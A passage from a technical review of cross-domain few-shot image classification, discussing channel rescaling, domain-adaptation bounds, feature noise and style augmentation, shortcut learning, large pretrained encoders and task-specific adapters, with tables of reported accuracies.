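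Real embeddings have hundreds of channels, so small errors can add up even if no single channel dominates. Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, studied this problem for gene data, which may include thousands of measurements per patient but only a few dozen patients. They simulated two classes with 4,500 features, only about 90 of which had means that differed between the classes, and gave the classifier 30 examples per class. The classifier divided each feature by its estimated standard deviation, then applied the nearest-mean rule.

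With all the features, the error rate was 25.2%. Using only the features with the largest true differences between the class means lowered it to 0.2% at best. With a ranking estimated from the 60 examples, the lowest error was 1.3%. Correcting for spread was evidently not enough, because thousands of useless features still made the means unreliable.

Fan and Fan also proved that this rule can do no better than guessing in the worst case. With p features and n examples in total, let C be the smallest allowed sum of (g/s)² over all features. If C becomes negligible compared with √(p/n) as p outgrows n, the worst-case error approaches 50%. This can happen even when a classifier with exact means would make almost no mistakes.

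### Channels that are better left out

In *Less is More*, Luo, Zou and colleagues (2023) asked how many channels of a pretrained encoder a few-shot task needs. They ranked the channels by the ratio |g| / (s₁ + s₂), averaged over all pairs of classes in the task, and removed them starting with the lowest. They then fitted a linear classifier to the remaining channels. As in the 2022 paper, they computed the ranking from the full target dataset.

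The main experiment tested a ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, on 2,000 5-way 1-shot aircraft tasks. The error rate was 56.94% with all the channels and 50.86% with about 110 of them (5%). About 1% of the channels did as well as the full set. Luo and colleagues call this feature redundancy, although most of the extra channels reduce accuracy in few-shot tasks.

No fixed set of channels would work for every task. More than 85% of the channels were among the ten most useful for at least one pair of aircraft models. A high share is partly to be expected, because 100 models form 4,950 pairs, which gives 49,500 top-ten places for about 2,000 channels. But when the channels were ranked by average size instead, only about 1% ever reached the top ten, and most of these were of little use in most tasks. An encoder therefore gives the most weight to nearly the same few channels whichever aircraft it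 has to tell apart.

#### How this changes the first account

The 2022 paper treats channel bias as a problem of scale that the right weights would correct. The follow-up tested this by removing the weakest channels and scaling the rest with the 2022 formula. Removing them still raised accuracy, so in a few-shot task the best weight for some channels is zero.

The formula can give weak channels too much weight because its derivation assumes exact means and does not account for the number of examples. A channel with a small but real difference between the classes can help when the means are exact, but in a 1-shot task the noise it adds to the prototypes can outweigh that benefit.

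Luo and colleagues illustrate redundancy with two Gaussian classes and two channels. In channel 1 the class means are −1 and 1 and the standard deviation is 0.6. In channel 2 the means are −10 and 10 and the standard deviation is 10. Both channels help distinguish the classes, but channel 1 separates them better.

| Channels used | Nearest mean, 1 example per class | Nearest mean, 500 examples | Linear classifier, 500 examples |
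|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 only | 90.83 | 95.21 | 95.20 |
| Both | 75.87 | 84.37 | 97.36 |

With 500 examples, the linear classifier can learn to rely mostly on channel 1 and still use what channel 2 adds. The nearest-mean rule cannot, because the class means really are far apart in channel 2, so the channel keeps its large weight. Tests on traffic signs gave similar results. Removing channels stopped helping a linear classifier once there were dozens of examples per class, but it still helped the nearest-mean rule with hundreds.

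In the Gaussian example, channel 2 lowers accuracy only because of its scale, so it needs a different weight rather than removal. If the classifier divides each channel by its standard deviation, using both channels gives about 92% accuracy with one example per class, slightly more than channel 1 alone. With exact means, using both gives 97.4%.

For Gaussian classes with exact means and uncorrelated channels, there is a precise condition for this kind of harm. Let g₁ and g₂ be the differences between the class means in the two channels, and let r be the ratio g/s in channel 1 divided by the same ratio in channel 2. If r is greater than 1, adding channel 2 raises the error of the nearest-mean rule when

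(g₂/g₁)² > 2/(r² − 1).

In the example, the left side is 100 and the right side is 1.125. The follow-up also has a theorem about when an extra channel does harm, but its conditions cover only the ratios g/s and the number of examples, not scale. The theorem cannot be true as stated. In one counterexample, the means are 10 apart with a standard deviation of 1 in channel 1, and 0.2 apart with a standard deviation of 0.1 in channel 2. With enough examples, these values meet the theorem's conditions, yet adding channel 2 very slightly lowers the error.

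#### Estimating the weights from a few images

All these gains depend on knowing which channels are useful. Fan and Fan could estimate that from 30 examples per class, but Luo and colleagues found that one or a few images were not enough to identify the harmful channels. Two images per class even gave worse estimates than one, because Luo and colleagues assumed the same spread in every channel when they had one image but estimated each channel's spread when they had two.

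Their practical method takes five random crops of each support image, estimates the ratios from these crops, and uses the ratios to rescale the channels without removing any. They tested it with linear classifiers on six pretrained encoders and 11 datasets. With five examples per class, it raised CLIP's accuracy by 0.3 to 6.6 points. With one example per class, it made no difference on several datasets for DINOv2, a large self-supervised encoder. Rough estimates are therefore useful for shrinking doubtful channels, even when they are too unreliable to decide which to delete.

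### When fine-tuning removes the problem

Fine-tuning can correct the scales by changing the encoder. Luo and colleagues tested this in 2022 on held-out miniImageNet classes, with up to 400 labelled images per class. The fixed function helped the nearest-mean rule by about the same amount regardless of the number of images. It helped a linear classifier less as images were added, and it did not improve a fine-tuned network. They concluded that fine-tuning largely removes channel bias.

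Luo and colleagues found that fine-tuning was the most accurate method with many images but was less accurate than a frozen encoder with few, even though they had chosen the fine-tuning settings on the test set. They tested new classes but familiar kinds of images, so the experiment provides little evidence about fine-tuning in a new domain.

A 2025 extended version of the follow-up tests fine-tuning on other domains. Removing channels still helped a fine-tuned ResNet-50 on 1-shot aircraft tasks, where it did best with about 255 channels (12%). Rescaling the channels with weights estimated from crops also helped. The table shows the ResNet-50's 5-way 5-shot results, with accuracies in percent and gains in points.

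| Dataset | Frozen encoder, linear classifier | Gain from rescaling | Fine-tuned encoder | Gain from rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 73.68 | 4.1 | 81.11 | 3.4 |
| Aircraft | 57.37 | 3.7 | 59.83 | 4.7 |
| Fungi | 71.47 | 4.0 | 74.63 | 2.9 |
| Skin lesions | 40.56 | 2.3 | 53.23 | 3.7 |
| Diseased leaves | 89.48 | 1.8 | 92.20 | 1.1 |
| EuroSAT | 84.71 | 0.8 | 87.69 | 0.3 |
| ChestX | 24.75 | 0.1 | 24.76 | 0.2 |

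Fine-tuning raised accuracy on every dataset, by as much as 12.7 points on skin lesions, but rescaling helped about as much after fine-tuning as before. Twenty-five images are evidently too few for fine-tuning to correct the channels fully. Luo and colleagues suggest that rescaling gives the training a better starting point. With CLIP, fine-tuning was less accurate than a linear classifier on most of the datasets, and rescaling then raised accuracy by up to 8.6 points.

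## Training for unseen domains: varied features and shortcuts

Rescaling channels and fine-tuning both start from a trained encoder. Another approach changes the training itself so that the encoder works better in unseen domains. This approach treats ProtoNet's drop in accuracy as a failure of out-of-distribution generalisation, and a body of theory covers when training in one domain is enough for another.

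### What domain-adaptation theory can guarantee

The standard result, which Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010, limits the error of a classifier h in the target domain:

target error of h ≤ source error of h + D + J.

D measures how different the two domains are for the type of classifier in use. Two classifiers of that type can disagree on one share of the source images and another share of the target images, and D is the largest gap between those shares for any pair. It is usually written as half the "HΔH-divergence". J, the best joint error, is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single classifier of that type can achieve. With a source error of 5%, a D of 10% and a J of 4%, the target error is at most 19%.

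*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, outlines the proof. Let h* be the classifier with the lowest joint error.

1. If h is wrong about a target image, then either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h* plus the share of target images on which they disagree.
2. That share exceeds the share of source images on which they disagree by at most D.
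3. They can disagree on a source image only if at least one of them is wrong, so the source share is at most the sum of their source errors.

The two errors of h* add up to J, which gives the bound.

When the new domain shares no classes with the training data, this bound is useless in its direct form, and so is the guarantee based on tight source clusters. A classifier trained to name lions and buses never outputs the name of a skin lesion, so its error on lesions is 100%, and the bound must be at least that high however similar the images look.

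One way around this is to use a question with the same possible answers in both domains, such as whether two images show the same class. The prediction can be yes when the encoder's embeddings of the two images are close enough, and the bound then applies to pairs of images. But D is likely to stay near its maximum, because two flexible networks can agree on nearly every pair of photographs and disagree on nearly every pair of X-rays. J is also unknown in advance. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that estimating it usually requires some labelled target data.

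Any training method for unseen domains has to assume something about how they will differ from the source. Suppose the target domain contains a kind of image that never occurs in the source, and two labelling rules agree on everything except those images, which they label oppositely. The source data are the same under both rules, so no method that learns from the source alone can guarantee a low error under both. In a few-shot task, the support set can reveal which rule applies, but only if the encoder has kept the relevant difference between the images.

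### Whether rankings carry over

Since theory gives no guarantee, researchers have to rely on experiments, and results on familiar tasks can mislead them. Besides the change of ranking on miniImageNet, Setlur and colleagues found other cases where the same trained networks compared differently on familiar and new classes. Two methods based on conventional pretraining beat every episodic method on new classes, but neither matched the best episodic method on new images of the training classes. Training ProtoNet with 20 classes per episode instead of five raised its accuracy on new miniImageNet classes but lowered it on the training classes.

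The ranking of methods does not always change. Zappos is a collection of shoe photographs in which each task is to recognise shoes with two particular attributes. ProtoNet ranked first there on familiar attributes and first or tied for first on new ones.

Deciding when to stop training is also hard. In one ProtoNet run on miniImageNet, accuracy on the test classes started to fall after epoch 30 while accuracy on the validation classes did not. On FC-100, a benchmark of small photographs, the version of the model with the best validation accuracy scored 0.7 to 1.2 points lower than the best version available.

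The choice of test classes adds further uncertainty. Setlur and colleagues compared two trained networks, whose accuracies differed by 0.5 points over 120 classes, on random sets of 20 classes. The worse network scored higher in 15% of cases. Gains of about one point, which are common among methods for unseen domains, are therefore weak evidence when they come from a single small benchmark.

### Random scaling and shifting of features

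Tseng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification via Learned Feature-Wise Transformation*, assume that a new domain changes the distribution of an encoder's features, and they imitate such changes during training. They add a layer to each block of the encoder that replaces every value z in a channel with

z′ = a·z + b.

The scale a comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean 1 and the shift b from one with mean 0. Every channel gets its own a and b, which apply at all positions in the image. For example, if a channel has the values 0.2 and 0.6 at two positions, a scale of 1.5 and a shift of −0.1 change them to 0.2 and 0.8. The layers are active only in training. They are meant to stop the classifier from depending on the exact feature distribution of the source domain.

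The parameter θ sets the standard deviation of the noise, which is ln(1 + e^θ). In the fixed version, θ is 0.3 for scales and 0.5 for shifts, so the standard deviations are about 0.85 and 0.97. This noise is strong enough to make about one scale in eight negative, which turns the channel's high values into low ones.

Tseng and colleagues tested the layers with MatchingNet, RelationNet and a graph neural network (GNN), which passes information between the support and query images before classifying. They did not test ProtoNet. All three methods used a ResNet-10 pretrained conventionally on the miniImageNet classes. The table shows how fixed noise changed 5-way 5-shot accuracy, in percentage points.

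| Method | Held-out miniImageNet classes | Birds | Cars | Places | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatchingNet | +1.6 | +3.9 | +2.3 | +1.4 | −4.8 |
| RelationNet | +2.8 | +1.7 | +2.6 | +3.0 | +1.1 |
| GNN | +1.1 | +4.7 | +0.6 | +3.1 | +1.3 |

Accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 tests on new domains, by an average of 1.7 points over all 12. With one example per class, however, accuracy on cars fell slightly for all three methods. The average gain on new miniImageNet classes was 1.8 points, no smaller than on the other datasets. Tseng and colleagues explain that features differ slightly even between the training and test classes of one dataset. But noise often reduces overfitting, and that alone could produce similar gains on every dataset.

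#### Learning the size of the noise

The best amount of noise is hard to guess. When Tseng and colleagues set θ to 1 for both scales and shifts, MatchingNet's 5-shot accuracy on birds fell to 42.83%, compared with 55.23% at the usual setting and 51.37% without noise. A separate θ for every scale and shift in the network would mean choosing 1,920 numbers. Their second version learns these numbers from several source datasets:

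1. Pick two source datasets at random. One plays the part of the known domain and the other that of the unseen domain.
2. Update the classifier on a task from the first dataset, with the noise layers switched on.
3. Switch the noise off and compute the updated classifier's loss on a task from the second dataset.
4. Change the noise sizes in the direction that would have made this loss lower.

For these tests, the models were trained on miniImageNet and three of the other four datasets, then tested on the fourth. Averaged over the three methods and four test datasets, 5-shot accuracy was 55.3% without noise, 56.2% with fixed noise and 58.6% with learned noise. Learned noise gave higher accuracy than no noise in all 12 cases.

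Even without any noise, training on several datasets raised the average by 2.6 points over training on miniImageNet alone, a larger gain than fixed noise had brought. For RelationNet, learning the noise from miniImageNet alone did not clearly improve on the fixed settings. Learning what kind of variation to simulate appears to require real differences between domains.

### The reversal on more distant images

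Guo and colleagues tested the fixed version on their benchmark of leaves, satellite images, skin lesions and X-rays, with the recommended noise settings. Average accuracy fell from 59.78% to 56.72% for ProtoNet, from 50.21% to 46.55% for MatchingNet and from 54.48% to 52.6% for RelationNet. The table shows the first two changes in percentage points.

| Dataset | ProtoNet, 5 shots | 20 shots | 50 shots | MatchingNet, 5 shots | 20 shots | 50 shots |
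|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CropDiseases | −7.0 | −2.3 | −3.6 | −3.7 | −1.5 | +17.2 |
| EuroSAT | −6.0 | −6.5 | −1.8 | −8.4 | −13.7 | +8.3 |
| ISIC2018 | −0.7 | −5.7 | −2.2 | −6.3 | −13.7 | −21.4 |
| ChestX | −0.3 | −1.3 | +0.8 | −1.1 | −0.4 | +0.9 |

The noise lowered ProtoNet's accuracy in 11 of 12 settings. Without the noise, MatchingNet's accuracy collapsed oddly at 50 examples per class on leaves and satellite images. The noise happened to reverse part of that collapse, so MatchingNet's average understates the harm. With 5 and 20 examples per class, the noise lowered MatchingNet's average accuracy by 4.9 and 7.3 points, respectively.

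With simulated variation, ProtoNet lost the most accuracy on satellite images and leaves, the two domains where source training helps most. It lost almost none on X-rays, where its accuracy was already close to chance. This pattern doesn't quite fit the explanation that simulated variation works for small shifts and fails for large ones. The noise may have damaged features that would otherwise have transferred.

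Other results also contradict a general reversal. In a table of 5-shot results that Zhou compiled, the noise raised RelationNet's accuracy from 65.56% to 69.13% on EuroSAT and from 72.86% to 75.78% on CropDiseases, with almost no change on skin lesions or X-rays. The source dataset and encoder size matched those in Guo and colleagues' tests, so training details probably determine whether the noise helps. One such detail may be conventional pretraining, which Tseng and colleagues found made a large difference to these methods. The only evidence here on ProtoNet is Guo and colleagues' negative result.

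### Why simulated variation may miss the real shift

Scaling and shifting a channel can strengthen, weaken or offset its output, but can't make it respond to a new pattern. The noise helps only if later layers learn to rely on a wider range of the features that earlier layers already detect.

Random noise also varies each channel independently, whereas a real change of domain affects many channels together. A grey X-ray, for example, turns off all the channels that respond to colour and increases the activation of others that respond to soft edges. Independent draws across hundreds of channels will almost never produce that combination.

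Style-based augmentation tries to choose more relevant changes. Fu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *StyleAdv*, attribute the gap between domains to visual style. In this line of work, the style of an image is the mean m and standard deviation s of each channel over all positions in the image. To give an image the style m′ and s′, a program replaces each value z with

s′(z − m)/s + m′.

This is again a scale and a shift, with a = s′/s and b = m′ − m·s′/s. StyleAdv differs in that it changes the style in a direction that raises the loss, so training concentrates on styles the network handles poorly. These styles still come from the source images, and changing the style doesn't change what a photograph shows. It may make a street scene look something like a painting, but it can't supply new content such as a lung.

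Karania and Maul tested training on simulated domains with a frozen encoder. They trained a small network that adjusts the embeddings of a query and its support images to each other before the classifier computes class means. In half the training tasks, they altered the source images to simulate another domain, using the same simulated domain for support and query images. Compared with ordinary training of the same network, this changed accuracy by between −0.42 and +0.02 points on birds, satellite images and skin lesions, and none of the six differences was distinguishable from zero. The results suggest that variation in training is of little use to a classifier whose features cannot change, but they don't show whether an encoder would benefit, because only the small network learned from the altered images.

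### Shortcuts in small training tasks

Zhou gives a different reason why ProtoNet loses accuracy in new domains. Neural networks have a simplicity bias, which means they tend to learn the simplest feature that separates the classes and neglect more complex ones. In a training episode with five classes, colour or shape alone may be enough. Such a feature is a shortcut, because it works within the source domain but has little to do with what makes an object a member of its class. Shortcuts differ from supervision collapse, which concerns details that don't help to separate the source classes. The features neglected because of a shortcut would have helped, but the network learned a simpler one first.

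A small calculation shows how much the number of classes matters. Suppose every source class has one of ten colours, assigned at random, and the classifier knows only the colour. It guesses whenever several classes in the episode share it. With n classes its expected accuracy is

(1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (0.1n).

That is 82% with five classes, 44% with 20 and 16% with all 64 training classes of miniImageNet. A crude feature can therefore achieve high accuracy when training uses only a few classes at a time. But the same encoder has to handle every episode, including those with two red classes, so the remaining 18% of errors still push it to learn other features. The shortcut persists only if simplicity bias is strong enough to outweigh that pressure.

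If this account is right, episodes with more classes should produce features that transfer better. This fits Snell and colleagues' preference for 20 or 30 classes, and Setlur and colleagues' finding that 20-way training improved accuracy on new classes but reduced it on old ones. However, harder tasks may simply teach finer distinctions, which would also explain both results.

*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) gives more direct evidence that networks take shortcuts in general. In one experiment, each image was a collage of a handwritten digit and a small CIFAR photograph, and either half was enough to predict the label in the training set. A standard network relied mostly on the digit, the simpler of the two. Replacing its activation function, the non-linear step applied to each value inside the network, could make it rely more on the photograph. The experiment establishes the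 bias because the researchers knew both features and could test each one separately. However, it used ordinary classification rather than few-class episodes or a ProtoNet.

### Local-global distillation

To counter shortcuts, Zhou trains a ProtoNet to recognise parts of an image as well as the whole. The method, LDP-net, starts from a conventionally pretrained ResNet-10 and keeps two copies of it, a global encoder and a local one. Each training episode has five steps:

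1. The global encoder computes the prototypes and the class probabilities of each whole query image, as in a normal ProtoNet.
2. The program cuts six random crops from each query and shrinks them. The local encoder embeds the crops, and the program compares them with the same prototypes.
3. One loss term penalises differences between the class probabilities of the whole image and those of its own crops.
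4. Another term does the same with crops from a different query image of the same class. Its weight is 0.15, against 1 for the first.
5. The program updates the global encoder by gradient descent on these two terms plus the usual ProtoNet loss. It then moves each weight of the local encoder 0.2% of the way towards the corresponding global weight.

The last step makes the local encoder a running average of the global encoder over roughly the last 500 updates. The averaging should smooth out the effect of individual episodes, which each contain a different set of classes. After training, only the global encoder remains.

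Matching parts to wholes is based on the idea that a wing and a whole bird belong to the same class in any domain. A network that recognises birds only by their outline will fail on a crop of the wing, so it has to learn other features too. But a crop of a red bus is still red, and the method as Zhou describes it does not change the colours of the crops. It therefore discourages shortcuts based on shape but does little to discourage those based on colour, which Zhou gives as an example of a shortcut.

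The table shows what each component added. All versions classify by Euclidean distance to class means, and the figures are 5-way 5-shot accuracy in percent.

| Version | Birds | Cars | EuroSAT | Skin lesions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | 58.98 | 41.16 | 74.44 | 40.42 | 53.8 |
| With conventional pretraining | 61.94 | 46.56 | 81.44 | 44.01 | 58.5 |
| Plus matching to its own crops | 63.80 | 49.58 | 80.22 | 45.00 | 59.7 |
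| Plus matching to another image's crops | 64.01 | 49.69 | 80.07 | 45.35 | 59.8 |
| Plus running average (full method) | 68.94 | 51.61 | 80.26 | 46.42 | 61.8 |

The full method beat the original ProtoNet by 8.1 points on average, but 4.7 of those points came from conventional pretraining. Matching whole images to crops, the part that addresses shortcuts, added 1.3 points, and the running average added 2.0. On EuroSAT, the full method was 1.2 points worse than the pretrained ProtoNet. The crops helped more with one example per class, where the two matching terms together raised average accuracy from 40.7% to 43.4% and improved it in all four domains.

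For the main comparison with other methods, Zhou replaced the class means with logistic regression. With five examples per class, LDP-net averaged 62.60% over eight target datasets, compared with 61.05% for fine-tuning a conventional encoder. That is a good result for a frozen encoder, but fine-tuning was still better on skin lesions, and LDP-net reached only 26.67% on X-rays. The choice of settings may also have raised LDP-net's results slightly. The *Supplementary Document for "Revisiting Prototypical Network for Cross Domain Few-Shot Learning"* compares settings on birds, cars, satellite images and skin lesions, which are also test domains. Most settings had little effect, though accuracy on skin lesions varied by 1.5 points with crop size.

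### Whether shortcuts are the cause

If a method designed to prevent shortcuts improves accuracy, that does not prove that shortcuts caused the original drop in accuracy. Crops give the network more varied training images, and averaging weights often improves a network for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Zhou did not report a version that simply adds the same crops to the training images, which would separate the effect of more varied images from the effect of matching parts to wholes.

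Zhou also presents maps of the image regions that influence each network. The pretrained ProtoNet responded mainly to small parts of an object, while LDP-net responded to more of it. The maps do not show which property of those regions the network uses. A narrow focus on a bird's beak could be right for telling species apart, and a network that relied only on colour could respond to the whole bird. In a second comparison, random changes to the weights raised LDP-net's loss on birds more gradually. This is evidence of stability but has no specific connection to shortcuts.

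The large gain from pretraining may support Zhou's account better than the maps do. Conventional training teaches the network to separate all 64 classes at once, and colour alone gives only 16% accuracy on that task in the calculation above. But pretraining also adds much more training and compares many more images with each other, which could also explain the gain.

A convincing test would adapt the collage experiment to few-class episodes. One could attach a simple feature and a complex one to every source class, train a ProtoNet with 5, 20 and 64 classes per episode, and test it on target tasks that require the complex feature. If reliance on the simple feature fell steadily as the number of classes rose, few-class episodes would be a cause of that reliance. Shortcuts plausibly contribute to ProtoNet's loss of accuracy in new domains, but how much is not yet known.

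### Language and shortcuts in the target domain

According to recent work, shortcuts can also arise in the target domain, where a network may adapt to accidental features of the few labelled images. *Language Does Matter for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Visual Feature Enhancement* (CVPR 2026) uses written descriptions to counter this, both during fine-tuning on the support set and at test time, but not during training on the source domain.

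A captioning model describes each image, and a large language model describes the domain as a whole, including its typical style and background. A small attention module then adds the encoded text to the visual features. According to a summary on the website Paper Notes, this raised average accuracy on the four datasets of Guo and colleagues' benchmark by 2.5% to 4.8% with one example per class and by 1.9% to 3.3% with five, depending on the method it was added to. StyleAdv, one of those methods, gained the least but still improved, so the descriptions helped even after source training with varied styles.

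The captioning model has learned from far more images than the encoder, so its captions can add new information. The gains may therefore come from this information rather than from language removing shortcuts. How much information a caption adds depends on the domain. In the *Supplementary Document for "Language Does Matter for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Visual Feature Enhancement"*, an example caption for a skin lesion mentions its dark centre and lighter background, which might help to identify it. The example for a chest X-ray mentions only the chest and its internal anatomy, which would be true whatever the disease.

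Paper Notes describes the encoded text as a single vector. If that is accurate, the vector always receives an attention weight of 1, because attention divides a total weight of 1 among the available items. The module would then add the same learned vector at every position of the image, whatever the visual features are. This could still improve the features, but the network would not be selecting the relevant words for each part of the image.

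*VT-FSL* (2025) combines text with the support images and adds synthetic images to make up for the shortage of real ones. Its training loss pulls the three kinds of embedding together by shrinking the volume they span. The paper reports the best results at the time on ten benchmarks, some of them cross-domain, but the extra text and images could each improve accuracy without changing how much the network relies on shortcuts.

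Models that compare images with class names can still learn shortcuts. *Addressing Exacerbated Attention Sink for Source-Free Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2026) shows that fine-tuning such models on a few target images mostly improved the match for image patches that were already close to the class names and so were easy to align. The match improved less for the patches that distinguish the classes, which started further away. In *Mind the Discriminability Trap in Source-Free Cross-domain Few-shot Learning*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues also found that training such models to separate the classes better by visual features alone lowered their accuracy in new domains.

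## Prototypes on large pretrained encoders

Most of the encoders so far were trained only on miniImageNet or ImageNet. If narrow training causes the loss of accuracy in new domains, an encoder trained on many more classes should lose less. Karania and Maul tested the plain prototype rule on a frozen ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer with about 22 million weights. It cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, combines information across the patches over several layers, and outputs an embedding of 384 numbers. It had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes, and then on the thousand classes of standard ImageNet.

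With five examples per class, accuracy was 98.3% on miniImageNet, 97.9% on birds, 82.8% on satellite images and 38.9% on skin lesions. With one example, it was 93.3% on birds, 62.1% on satellite images and 28.4% on lesions. The earlier ProtoNets, trained on miniImageNet, scored about 62% on birds, 73% on satellite images and 40% on lesions with five examples. So the larger encoder removed nearly all the errors on birds and about a third of those on satellite images, but did not help with lesions.

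The lesion comparison is only rough because Karania and Maul used the 2019 ISIC data, which has eight classes instead of seven.

The result on birds needs more caution because pretraining probably included many of the test species. ImageNet has many bird classes, and Karania and Maul warn that pretraining may also have included the miniImageNet test classes. Some of the 97.9% may therefore reflect species that the encoder had already learned from thousands of labelled photographs. Any such overlap doesn't affect comparisons between methods that share the encoder, but it makes the drop from birds to satellite images larger than the change in image type alone would.

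A much smaller encoder came close to the same accuracy on satellite images. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-10 without labels on the miniImageNet training classes, which contain only 38,400 images (*How Well Do Self-Supervised Methods Perform in Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning?*). With the encoder frozen, a linear classifier fitted to five examples per class reached 81.1% accuracy on EuroSAT satellite images and 43.7% on skin lesions. The same network trained with labels scored 78.6% and 43.1%.

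On new miniImageNet classes, the order was reversed. With class means, the label-trained encoder scored 75.4% and the self-supervised one 60.1%. So an encoder's accuracy on everyday objects is a poor guide to its accuracy on satellite images, which limits what we can infer from the 98% that large encoders now reach on miniImageNet.

### Prototypes that change with the query

A ProtoNet compares every query with the same class means. If a class's few support images happen to be unrepresentative, a prototype adjusted to the query at hand might work better. Karania and Maul tested this with WIPT, the small network that they also trained on simulated domains. It works between the frozen encoder and the prototype rule:

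1. Put the embeddings of one query and all the support images into a list. A 5-way 5-shot task gives 26 vectors.
2. Pass the list through two transformer layers, which change each vector according to the others.
3. Average the changed support vectors of each class. The resulting prototypes depend on the query.
4. Assign the changed query vector to the nearest of these prototypes.

The next query starts again from the original embeddings. WIPT has 3.5 million weights, which Karania and Maul trained on miniImageNet tasks and then kept fixed. As a control, they trained a network of the same size that changes only the support embeddings and never receives the query. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs for the two trained networks.

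| Test | Fixed prototypes | Support embeddings changed | Query-dependent prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 1 shot | 93.26 | 93.58 | 93.47 |
| Satellite images, 1 shot | 62.09 | 63.02 | 64.16 |
| Skin lesions, 1 shot | 28.40 | 28.01 | 28.18 |
| Birds, 5 shots | 97.88 | 97.81 | 97.79 |
| Satellite images, 5 shots | 82.76 | 81.46 | 82.04 |
| Skin lesions, 5 shots | 38.92 | 37.39 | 38.38 |

With one example per class, query-dependent prototypes gained 2.07 points on satellite images and 0.21 on birds but lost 0.22 on lesions, and each difference had the same sign in all five runs. With five examples per class, fixed prototypes had the highest mean in every domain, but their lead over query-dependent prototypes was too small to distinguish from zero.

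The gain on satellite images is the balance of many changes in both directions. Out of every 100 queries, WIPT corrected 6.2 errors and turned 4.2 correct answers into errors. If a is the accuracy of fixed prototypes, r the share of their errors that WIPT corrects, and b the share of their correct answers that it spoils, accuracy changes by

(1 − a)r − ab.

WIPT therefore helps only if r/b is greater than a/(1 − a). For satellite images with one example, the required ratio was 1.6 and WIPT achieved 2.5. With five examples, fixed prototypes make fewer errors, so the required ratio rose to 4.8, and WIPT achieved only 3.6. For birds with five examples, the required ratio was 46 and WIPT achieved 31. Because the required ratio rises with accuracy, it is hard for any general-purpose correction to improve an already accurate classifier.

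WIPT's result on lesions falls short even after allowing for the formula. With one example per class, most answers on lesions are wrong, so a ratio of 0.40 would have been enough, but WIPT achieved 0.35.

WIPT mostly changed close decisions. The 20% of queries nearest the boundary between classes accounted for 68% of the answers that changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong on 1-shot satellite images, and for at least 91% in the other five settings. Giving the network up to five queries at once, so that it could learn more about the target domain, did not reliably help.

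Karania and Maul also altered the averaging step, using one trained copy of WIPT on 5-shot tasks. Weighting the mean toward support images that resembled the query changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points in all three domains. Replacing the mean with the single nearest support vector lowered accuracy by 0.5 points on birds, 4.8 on satellite images and 3.0 on lesions.

Given these results, averaging is unlikely to be the main cause of the failures on satellite images and lesions. One-shot tasks also support this, because accuracy is even lower there although each prototype is a single image and involves no averaging. But WIPT changes the query as well as the prototypes, so it cannot isolate the effect of the prototypes, as Karania and Maul acknowledge. Its weights also come from miniImageNet. A rule that estimates the spread of the target classes from target data can still improve on plain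 means, as the results with Mahalanobis distance showed.

### Training small adapters on the support set

If the encoder's features suit the target classes badly, a program can change them with the target support set. Training millions of weights on a few dozen images risks overfitting, so Li, Liu and Bilen (2021), in *Cross-domain Few-shot Learning with Task-specific Adapters*, freeze the encoder and train small additions to its layers. If a layer computes f(h) from an input h, the adapted layer computes

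f(h) + αh,

where α is a matrix that mixes the channels in the same way at every position of the image. The original output stays in the sum, so α only has to learn a correction. For each new task, the method works as follows:

1. Attach adapters to the convolutional layers of a frozen ResNet-18, and put a linear map after the last layer.
2. Embed the support images and compute the class means.
3. Compute the prototype loss on the support images themselves, and change only the adapters and the linear map to lower it. Repeat this for 40 steps.
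4. Embed the queries with the adapted encoder and assign each one to the nearest class mean.

The additions have about 13% as many weights as the encoder. The result is still a nearest-prototype classifier, but each task gets its own embedding.

Li and colleagues tested this on Meta-Dataset, using the same eight training datasets and five other datasets as the Simple CNAPS tests. The next table shows average accuracies in percent.

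| Fitted to the support set | Classifier | Eight training datasets | Five other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Class means | 79.2 | 64.9 |
| Covariances | Mahalanobis distance | 77.0 | 66.9 |
| Classifier only | Support vector machine | 77.3 | 68.8 |
| Linear map | Class means | 80.4 | 70.6 |
| Adapters | Class means | 79.5 | 76.5 |
| Adapters and linear map | Class means | 80.4 | 78.1 |
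| Whole encoder | Class means | 77.0 | 76.6 |

On the training datasets, class means were the best way to use the unchanged embeddings, and adapting the encoder added little. On the other five datasets, replacing class means with a support vector machine gained 3.9 points, while keeping class means and changing the embeddings gained up to 13.1. This agrees with Nakamura and Harada's results on birds, where most of the improvement also came from changing the encoder. Half of the 13.1 points came from traffic signs, where accuracy rose from 49.8% to 82.8%. The average gain on the other four datasets was 8.2 points.

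Li and colleagues also tested whether a trained network can predict the adapters for a new task, as in Simple CNAPS. For adapters that only rescale channels, predicted weights gave 64.5% accuracy on the five other datasets, slightly less than no adaptation. Training the same adapters directly on each support set gave 75.4%. The network had learned to predict adapters from eight datasets, and that learning evidently did not carry over to new ones.

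The adapters help more when there are more labelled images. On the five other datasets, adding them gained 7.5 points over training the linear map alone in standard Meta-Dataset tasks, which have up to 500 support images. The gain was 6.2 points with five examples per class and only 1.0 in 5-way 1-shot tasks.

Part of the reason is that support images are poor substitutes for queries, because each one helped to form its own prototype. With K examples from a class with covariance Σ, the difference between a support image and its prototype has covariance (1 − 1/K)Σ, while the difference between a new query and the prototype has covariance (1 + 1/K)Σ. With five examples, the factors are 0.8 and 1.2, so classifying support images in training is easier than classifying new queries. With one example, the support image is its own prototype, so training can push different classes apart but provides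 no information about how a class varies.

Adapters improve accuracy less when the encoder is better. For encoders trained only on ImageNet, adapters raised average accuracy on the twelve other datasets from 62.2% to 74.5% with a ResNet-18, and from 70.1% to 78.7% with a ResNet-34 that used larger images. The ResNet-34 without adapters was still less accurate than the ResNet-18 with them.

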